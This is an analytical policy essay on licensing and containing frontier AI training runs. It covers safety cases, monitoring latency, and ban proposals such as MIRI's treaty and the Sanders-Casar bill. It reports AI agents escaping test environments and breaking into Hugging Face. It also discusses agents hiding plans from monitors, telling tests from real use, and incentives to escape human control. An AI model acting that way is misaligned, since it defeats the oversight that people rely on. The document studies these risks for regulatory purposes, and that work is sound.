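The FAA can also use physics to write exact requirements. During part of the take-off, an airliner with two engines must have enough power to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. For commercial space launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001 per launch, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. *Certified Safe*, which gives these examples, recommends making requirements for AI as specific as possible. But it describes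 compiling a complete list, and showing that a model meets every item, as serious unsolved problems.

The isolated computers on which a company trains and tests a model are like the empty stretch of sea over which a test pilot flies. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their test area in July 2026, which an aircraft does not do.

In the comparison with drugs, small models correspond to animals, and evidence from either can mislead. In 2006, six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at a dose about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. Neither the animal tests nor the small dose prevented the harm, but it was limited to the six volunteers, all of whom survived.

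Letting a few testers use an early checkpoint that has no tools or internet connection is something like giving a small dose of a drug. This limits the harm from use but does little to prevent theft. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) observe in *An FDA for AI?* that a drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it for another purpose. An abandoned model, by contrast, needs protection from theft for as long as a copy exists.

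A reactor can be built safely because the fuel is loaded later, but training itself makes a model hazardous. A reactor construction permit is therefore more like a permit to build a data centre, and loading the fuel is more like starting a training run. After fuel loading, the NRC has sometimes limited a new reactor to 5 per cent of full power during its first tests, which limits the heat and radioactive material that the core can produce. Training with 5 per cent of the planned compute is similar, but no law of physics limits how dangerous the resulting model can be.

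Nuclear engineers also start with a list of known accidents, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. There is no such list for everything a model might do, but there is a reasonable one for the facility around it: someone steals the weights, an agent gets onto the internet, a monitor misses an alert, or the run fails to stop. The NRC's treatment of open questions would be useful here, because a developer could admit before training that it doesn't know whether its monitoring will catch an agent that escapes, and agree to find out before it gives the model any tools.

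Nuclear power also shows that requiring a second approval after construction can be expensive. The Shoreham reactor in New York cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local governments refused to take part in emergency planning. In 1989 the NRC created a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction. An AI regulator could not offer the same certainty, because the most important evidence about a model becomes available only during and after training. Developers would have to accept that they might finish training a model and not be allowed to use it.

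### Whether AI meets the conditions for this kind of regulation

Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The tests and the power to refuse approval reinforce each other, since the regulator needs good tests to make its decision and the company needs approval to sell its product. Carpenter and Ezell describe the conditions that help this system work for drugs, and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet.

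One condition for staged licensing is that everyone can tell what the regulator has approved. A drug is a particular molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients who take it can be combined. A model changes when someone fine-tunes it or gives it a new scaffold, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new model. This problem has grown since 2024. *Certified Safe* assumes that a developer trains a new generation every year or two, in a single scheduled run. OpenAI now makes improvements more often, so a Training Authorization would have to cover a series of smaller changes.

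Regulators also need to know what to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and can measure it and estimate its probability in a large trial. The worst harms from AI have never happened, so there are no comparable data, and testers tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the period before the 2008 crisis, when financial regulators ran stress tests that did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

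Finally, the regulator must be able to see what companies are doing. Government agencies in the United States employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI companies face far less scrutiny than banks. Even the FDA struggles to get companies to meet their commitments after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. This favours requiring companies to meet conditions before approval where possible, because they have more reason to comply while they are waiting for permission.

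Carpenter and Ezell do not rule the idea out. The FDA took most of a century to develop its system. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous medicines from sale but not block them beforehand. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a liquid medicine that the manufacturer had checked only for flavour, appearance and smell, and the next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that a drug works. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could learn in a similar way from lighter rules, such as incident reporting, but they acknowledge a weakness in this approach: society might not recover from the most severe accidents.

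### Whether one licensing body would be too broad or too powerful

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues against creating an AI licensing body. He thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for one body to manage, that the body would hold too much power over a fundamental technology, and that both the industry and its opponents would put political pressure on it.

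The objection about breadth applies more strongly to the final certificate than to permission to train. *Certified Safe* covers bias and misinformation as well as catastrophe in its requirements for release. A Training Authorization can be much narrower, because it only has to address harms that can occur before release. Other regulators can deal with particular uses. Under a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, a licensed model would still need the usual approvals in fields that have their own rules.

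Some proposals reach too far. Another version of ControlAI's plan would require a licence for any data centre capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which about 100 advanced chips can do. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 32 years. President Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second, which would complete the same run in 12 days. ControlAI's lower limit might catch a company that splits its training among many small sites, but it would also burden a great many data centres that pose no threat.

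The agency's power is harder to limit, because an agency that can't stop a training run adds little to existing laws. Legislators could publish the criteria for a decision, allow appeals, and make a pause expire unless the agency renews it. They could also copy the FDA's rule that a company may start its trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects. This would protect developers from unexplained delays, but dangerous runs would go ahead by default if the agency had too few experts to review them in time. That shortage could be serious, since the FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 staff, whereas *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government.

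An agency without enough expertise also has to trust what companies tell it. Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for the 737 MAX, and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems during certification. It later paid more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal fraud charge. *Certified Safe* argues that an AI company would have more to lose from deceiving its regulator, because its best model soon becomes outdated and it constantly needs approval for the next one, while Boeing seldom needs a new type certificate. This is a fair point about routine dishonesty, but it is less convincing when a company believes that its next model will put it permanently ahead. *Certified Safe* also regards secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to prevent.

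Ball would rely on public disclosure, government tests for national security risks, and a network of private organisations that check companies' safety claims. This would spread the work and the expertise, and private inspectors could examine a company's containment before a run as well as an agency could, but they couldn't order the company to wait. The forum post *Safety standards* suggests a way to separate inspection from the power to delay a run, by writing rules that forbid a specific step until a specific condition is met. For example, a rule might forbid a developer to continue training beyond a set number of operations until a regulator accepts its argument that the system is safe. Private testers could supply the evidence, and the agency would decide only whether the developer had met the condition.

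The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to focus regulation mainly on the large companies that develop frontier models, and less on individual models. A regulator would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, and it could examine a company's security and procedures without repeating the work for every run. However, a well-run company can still plan an unusually risky run. A company's licence could therefore cover runs that resemble its earlier ones, while a new training method, a much larger run or a less secure site would require separate authorization.

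## Can a training run be shown safe without knowing what the model will be able to do?

A regulator that has to authorise an unusual training run will find the capability estimates the hardest part of the application to check. It can rely on them less if it judges containment instead, by requiring the developer to show that its security and supervision would be good enough even if the model had a hazardous capability. Laboratories do something similar when they handle an unknown virus as if it were among the most dangerous.

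A developer can meet this requirement before training. Doing so supports training and testing the model, but leaves open whether anyone may use or release it.

### What a safety case contains

The usual form for such an argument is a safety case, a document that nuclear and aviation companies already use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has four parts:

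- **Objective:** what counts as safe enough. In their illustration, the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million a year.
- **Scope:** the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. If the model improves by more than the case allows for, the developer has to write a new one.
- **Argument:** the chain of claims that leads to the objective.
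- **Evidence:** the test results, expert judgements and other material that support the claims.

The developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the decision-makers read it. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer therefore has to explain why its precautions make the remaining risk acceptable, not just list them.

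Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety case with an "inability argument", that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence comes mainly from capability evaluations, so a developer cannot complete the argument before training. For more dangerous models, they suggest arguing that safeguards are effective, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They write mostly about deployment but note that a safety case could also inform a decision to start training. For that decision, the relevant safeguards are the ones that contain the model.

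| Argument | Claim | Main evidence | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause mass harm | Capability evaluations of the model | No, only forecasts |
| Containment | The model could not cause mass harm from where the company trains it, even with the abilities that the case assumes | Inspections, drills, and attempts by people and existing models to defeat the barriers | Yes |
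| Alignment | The model would act as its developers intend | Tests of its behaviour and reviews of its training | Only plans and results from earlier models |

### A containment argument in numbers

Suppose that a company plans a run and assumes, as its worst case, that the model will be able to complete hacking tasks twice as long as the best existing model can. The company claims that barriers will keep the model inside the training facility, that monitoring will notice if it gets out, and that staff will then stop it before it does serious damage. (A full case would also cover theft of the weights and misuse by employees.)

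All the figures here are invented. Against a model at the assumed level, the barriers fail in 1 per cent of runs, the monitors miss 5 per cent of escapes, and staff act too late in 10 per cent of the escapes that the monitors catch. The chance of serious damage is then

0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.00145

or about one run in 690. Late responses account for two-thirds of that risk. A perfect monitor would reduce the risk only to one in 1,000, whereas cutting late responses from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce it to about one in 1,700.

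Slow response has already been a weakness in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI expected its staff to pause any activity that appeared to have crossed a critical security boundary unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September incident, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

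### OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning

OpenAI proposed safety cases for training on 28 September 2026, while it was still holding back work on its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover internal use or release. They also do not cover pretraining or the decision to begin it. Reinforcement learning normally follows pretraining, so the proposed check comes partway through training, when the developer already has a base model to test.

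The technical part of the case deals with three subjects:

- **Alignment training** should avoid teaching the model to misbehave. Developers check the training tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating, and penalise models that try. They also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this should block the run. Automated graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions there.
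- **Containment** should hold even if alignment training has failed. Testers use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for gaps in the barriers, after first analysing whether it is safe to do so.
- **Monitoring** should detect unwanted actions as they happen, alert a person on duty and preserve records that nobody can alter afterwards. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

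Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews.

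The September text applied only to OpenAI and bound it loosely. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework to codify the practices. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These are still internal rules, which OpenAI can change.

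Requiring a safety case for a training run fixes a timing problem in OpenAI's earlier policy. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required safeguards during development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, so the duty depended on a finding about what the model could do. A safety case for the run is due whether or not anyone has made that finding.

OpenAI says that during training it relies most heavily on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This makes sense because a developer can test a barrier before the run, but not the behaviour of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

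### Amodei's second essay

In June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory tests before release, but by 30 November he wanted duties to begin much earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to pace frontier development. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

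Under the first element, a company would have to complete a risk assessment whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The assessment would include the risks from alignment, monitoring and security, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A developer can assess its monitoring and security before it has a model, so this duty avoids the catch-22. The government could also use a defined administrative process to block a training run, internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk.

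Amodei would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A regulator would need to forecast a model's capabilities to apply this limit before training, but could test checkpoints once training began.

OpenAI's leaders made a similar proposal within hours. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever their models were about to pass a defined level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the levels.

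It suggested defining them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss (e raised to the power of the loss), the quantity that developers forecast best. But it has the same weaknesses as loss as a guide to danger. In the earlier invented example, a model's success rate on hacking tasks rose from 5 to 50 per cent as its loss fell from 1.93 to 1.90, which would lower its perplexity only from 6.9 to 6.7. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would therefore combine perplexity with other evaluations.

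### The waiting period and Anthropic's delay

Under Amodei's speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before its work affected the next training run. It would not contain the run that produced the model, but it would reduce the need for forecasts at the next step, because the company would know more about the model helping to design its successor.

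Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says this version exempts alignment, security and other safety work, and objects that Anthropic alone decides which work is exempt.

Lifland estimates that if companies applied a 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement in their models from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and they measure only delay. How much the delay would improve safety depends on what people learn in the extra time.

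Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company did so to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that reproduces Amodei's announcement, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

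This applies containment reasoning before the first stage of training. Anthropic had no model to test but could still judge that its defences were not ready for one. Such a judgement naturally concerns security, because theft is the main danger during pretraining.

Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is a fair criticism of the postponement as a way to slow AI down, but it leaves out the benefit of better protection against theft.

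Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that the company itself decides when the work is good enough. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because on 26 October Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

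### Why the worst case is still a forecast

A containment argument holds only for a model no more capable than the case assumes. In the numerical example, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model turns out to be much better at hacking than the assumed worst case. Against such a model the barriers fail half the time and the monitors miss half of the escapes, while staff are as fast as before. The chance of serious damage is then

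0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.275

Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives

0.98 × 0.00145 + 0.02 × 0.275 ≈ 0.007

or about one run in 145. The total is nearly five times the figure in the company's case, and about four-fifths of it comes from the 2 per cent of runs in which the assumption is wrong. Better barriers against the expected model would barely reduce it.

However, the forecast is easier than the one an inability argument needs. The developer only has to predict a level that the model will not exceed, rather than a score, and it can set that level high. Setting it too high wastes money on security, whereas a developer that underestimates its model in an inability argument may train a dangerous model with no special protection.

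How high the ceiling needs to be depends on how fast models improve. On AISI's February 2026 trend for hacking tasks, which the next models exceeded, a ceiling of twice the best existing model would be out of date in less than five months, which is short for a frontier run with all its post-training. A ceiling of eight times the best existing model would last about 14 months.

Nobody could show that the barriers would hold against a model with no limits, particularly as people have to read the model's output to train and test it. A developer therefore can't avoid forecasting a model's capabilities by assuming it could do anything. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

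A developer can also leave a danger off its list of risks. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Thezvi worries about OpenAI's habit of listing risks and safeguards. He thinks the full set of guidelines would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Testing the barriers with weaker models

OpenAI tests its barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests found real flaws before training resumed in October. But they use existing models, so they can't show that the barriers will hold against the next model, which may be more capable.

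Even for a model of known ability, tests that find nothing support only a modest claim. If *n* independent attempts to escape all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes 300 failed attempts, and showing that it is below one in ten million takes 30 million. Attempts by copies of one model are also far from independent, because if the model doesn't understand a kind of flaw, every copy will miss it.

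A developer can partly compensate for using weaker attackers. It can give them advantages that the new model should not have, such as a plan of the barriers, more time or more copies working together. It can also repeat the exercise with checkpoints as the run proceeds, which brings the attackers closer to the finished model, although each exercise then carries some of the risk it is meant to measure. Finally, it can prefer barriers whose strength depends less on the attacker's skill. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, which leaves a model fewer routes to exploit than a filtered connection would. Someone still has to verify that the connection is absent, since the safety case for the September run relied on the assumption that it was.

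The evidence for monitoring has a similar limit. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July, and they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today. This is good evidence that the monitors would catch the same behaviour again, but weaker evidence that they would catch a model that has learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, or that behaves differently because it knows about the monitors.

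### What other industries do differently

Safety engineers also object to how AI researchers have adapted the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case normally begins at the start of a system's development and lasts until its retirement, whereas most work on frontier AI uses it to justify a model that the developer has already built and is about to deploy. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they flew successfully in tests.

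This criticism supports making a case before training and broadens what the case should contain. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might change its pretraining methods to limit what a model learns about weapons, or consider the dangers of a new design before building it. One of their examples is a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Choosing such a design weakens monitoring before the run begins, however good the monitoring software is.

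They also oppose a separate safety case for pretraining, because the stages affect one another and separate cases can hide this. The objection applies to OpenAI's guidelines, which focus on reinforcement learning. But a company has to decide whether to start a run, and it needs a safety argument when it makes that decision. A single safety case, with a new version for each decision, would meet most of the objection as long as reviewers of a later version could reopen the assumptions of an earlier one.

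The precedent from other industries is weaker for containment than it may seem. Containing a model is largely a security problem, and Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety and security apart and that applying safety methods to security has proved difficult. Even within safety engineering, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

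### Who checks the developer's case

A badly prepared safety case is what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. AI companies have strong reasons to produce such documents, because a rejected case can leave many expensive chips idle.

In his response to Amodei's essay, thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but can't see how to specify one that an unwilling company could not easily game. He names xAI and Meta as companies that might try, and adds that Anthropic already keeps one framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He has the same doubt about tests and audits, since most leading companies already carry them out and the results don't necessarily have consequences. OpenAI's vetoes are a partial safeguard, but all the managers who hold them work for the company. Thezvi would also give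 vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

Another approach is to bring in outside evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its alignment work and safeguards during training and internal use. They will have access to checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Apollo will place six people in the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than an employee would, which is what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them.

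Outsiders can check containment claims more easily than capability forecasts. An inspector can try to get a message out of the facility, or trigger a false alarm and time how long staff take to stop the run, without agreeing with the company about what the next model will be able to do. But deciding whether the assumed worst case is bad enough still takes judgement, and a company and its regulator can disagree about it in good faith.

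Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. He would still give the government the power to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. But he would rather control the pace of AI by capping the computing power companies devote to AI research than by relying on safety cases. A regulator could enforce a cap by counting chips and hours, with much less need to judge safety arguments. A company under the cap could still train a dangerous model in a badly secured facility, so the regulator would still need to inspect the run.

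## If training is banned until safety is shown, how could it be shown?

Some people would forbid training the most powerful systems instead of asking developers to contain them. They accept that nobody may build such a system if only tests of the finished system count as evidence. But inspectors would still need a way to recognise a forbidden system before it exists, and if the ban is meant to end, someone must be able to gather the evidence for ending it.

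### The argument that some agents cannot be tested

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue for a ban on one kind of system. They include two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The ban would cover long-term planning agents, which choose their actions by how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. The argument runs as follows:

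1. Such an agent has an incentive to escape human control, because people could otherwise stop it from achieving its goal.
2. A sufficiently capable agent would act on this incentive if it had the opportunity.
3. Tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Giving the agent a real opportunity to escape is unsafe, and without one its good behaviour is uninformative.
4. Developers should therefore not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

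The incentive in the first premise depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day and expects its operators to switch it off after 100 days, so behaving well is worth 100 units. If it tries to seize control of its reward, it has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding and continuing to earn one unit a day, and it earns nothing more if it fails. An attempt is worth only 50 units if the agent counts rewards over 1,000 days, so it behaves, but 500 units if it counts them over 10,000 days, so it makes the attempt.

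It is less clear that training produces agents that pursue a goal so consistently. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a short-term goal, and the break-in is not evidence of a long-term plan to escape human control.

The second premise is partly true by definition, since the ban covers only agents capable enough to take the opportunity. The third is more open to dispute. A tester can offer a fake opportunity, such as an apparently unguarded exit from a sealed network. The test is safe if the exit leads nowhere, and informative unless the agent can tell that the exit is fake.

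Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an agent is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous agent would recognise half of the fake opportunities and behave well only in those. If the agent passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.1 per cent. If a dangerous agent would instead recognise 95 per cent of the fake opportunities, ten passes reduce the chance only to about 37 per cent. If one clue gives away all ten tests, the last nine provide almost no further evidence.

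Tests have already revealed dangerous tendencies in existing models, as Anthropic's simulation did with Mythos 5. The third premise is therefore wrong about at least some current models, though it becomes more plausible as models get better at telling tests from real use. This supports a ban above some level of capability but doesn't settle what that level is.

Regulators would identify a forbidden agent in advance by the resources needed to build it. Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. Regulators would only have to estimate the minimum resources needed to build a dangerous model, not forecast what a particular model will do. They could estimate cautiously, but would then also ban harmless systems that need the same resources.

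*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) endorses the ban but describes agents that keep learning while people use them, which would make the ban harder to apply because there is no clear line between training and use. An agent could plan poorly when a company releases it and learn to plan very well while in use. A ban on building agents that plan very well would therefore also have to limit how existing agents may change.

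### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio and Russell signed the statement.

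Neither condition requires anyone to test a superintelligence. Scientists sometimes agree that an untested machine is safe. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, physicists concluded that its collisions would not destroy the Earth. They relied on theory and on evidence from cosmic rays, which had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years. AI researchers have no such natural record, so they would need a stronger theory or another kind of evidence.

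A government that put the Statement into law would also have to decide whose agreement counts. If 90 per cent of researchers expected a project to be safe and 10 per cent expected a catastrophe, it would have to decide whether that minority was enough to keep the ban in place. Public support is easier to measure, by polls or a vote, but it shows only that people accept the risk, not how large it is.

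The Statement gives no way to identify a superintelligence in advance. It describes the forbidden system by what it could do, which an inspector cannot observe while a training run is being planned. Russell said the Statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On that reading, its first condition requires a safety case that persuades most scientists.

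### A treaty based on compute

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty with more specific rules, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a research organisation that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and any post-training above 10²³. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

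This limit is far below the frontier. It would have ruled out Google's PaLM in 2022, though a developer could still train a model like Llama 3 8B under supervision.

The treaty would also require anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency, would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would struggle to complete a banned run.

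Inspectors can apply these limits without predicting what any particular model will do. But the limits rest on a forecast that models below them will not be dangerous. That forecast is easier to make than one about a new frontier model, because developers have already trained many models of this size. Better algorithms would gradually make it less reliable, so the draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. Enforcing that restriction is harder than counting chips, because researchers can develop an algorithm with very little equipment.

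MIRI also wants governments to learn about training in advance. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises a Senate bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. MIRI argues that a superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its developer used it.

The word "premature" in the treaty's title implies that the ban should eventually end. But a compute limit includes no test for when to end it, so the parties would have to agree on one.

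### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Both versions are in committee. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

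The sponsors narrowed the permanent ban's main definition before introducing the bill. When Sanders and Casar outlined *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 3 September, the definition covered systems that matched or exceeded human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models could arguably have met it. The definition in the 23 September announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

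Testers could confirm either kind of capability only in a system that already exists. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system able to disempower humanity might be able to prevent that.

The bill therefore needs an earlier warning, and it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Casar said the bill targets AI systems that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

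Testers could look for these characteristics in checkpoints and weaker models, provided they appear well before superintelligence. The department would have to set the levels carefully. Existing models can already write a convincing lie when asked, so a literal ban on systems able to deceive humans could cover products that millions of people use.

The temporary pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the department would adjust every year. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

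These conditions concern the regulator, not any model, so the government could meet them without learning how to test a system before training. They also make the length of the pause depend on politics. An administration that opposed the pause could write weak rules quickly, and one that wanted to extend it could delay hiring.

After the temporary pause, companies would have to submit plans and get government authorisation before developing advanced models, and get separate approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. They would also have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Inspectors could then examine containment before a training run. But if the department's rules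 required test results from the planned model, the pause would become permanent for every new model.

The criminal penalties would make forecasts important even if the rules did not require them. People who recklessly violate certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. If a training run produced a forbidden system, prosecutors would want to know what its managers had expected. A documented forecast that the model would be harmless could help their defence, while an alarming forecast that they had ignored could be used to convict them. Managers might respond by forecasting more carefully, or by avoiding written forecasts unless the law required them.

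| Proposal | How to identify a forbidden system before it exists | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | By the resources needed to build a sufficiently capable planning agent | Evidence other than ordinary testing, which they think is unlikely to reveal the danger |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No method | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support |
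| MIRI's draft treaty | By training compute, with controls on chips and research | Agreement that development is no longer premature |
| Sanders and Casar's permanent ban | By development plans, and by precursor characteristics in weaker systems | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders and Casar's temporary pause | By training compute | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |

### The objection that a ban could never end

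Critics argue, as they did against SB 1047, that nobody could gather the evidence needed to lift such a ban without breaking it. Dean Ball made this objection to the Statement on Superintelligence. He thought the statement could not be turned into policy, because scientists could hardly show that superintelligence was safe unless someone was allowed to build it. He feared that this permission would go to a single body controlled by governments.

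The objection is decisive against a ban that can be lifted only by testing the banned system, but none of the proposals here sets that condition. Applied to the Statement, the objection assumes that only such tests would persuade scientists, who might accept other evidence. Supporters of a ban still need to explain what that evidence could be.

### Evidence from weaker systems

Researchers could study systems below the limit and try to learn which training methods produce safe ones. To end a ban this way, they would have to show that those methods also work on a system that could escape human control.

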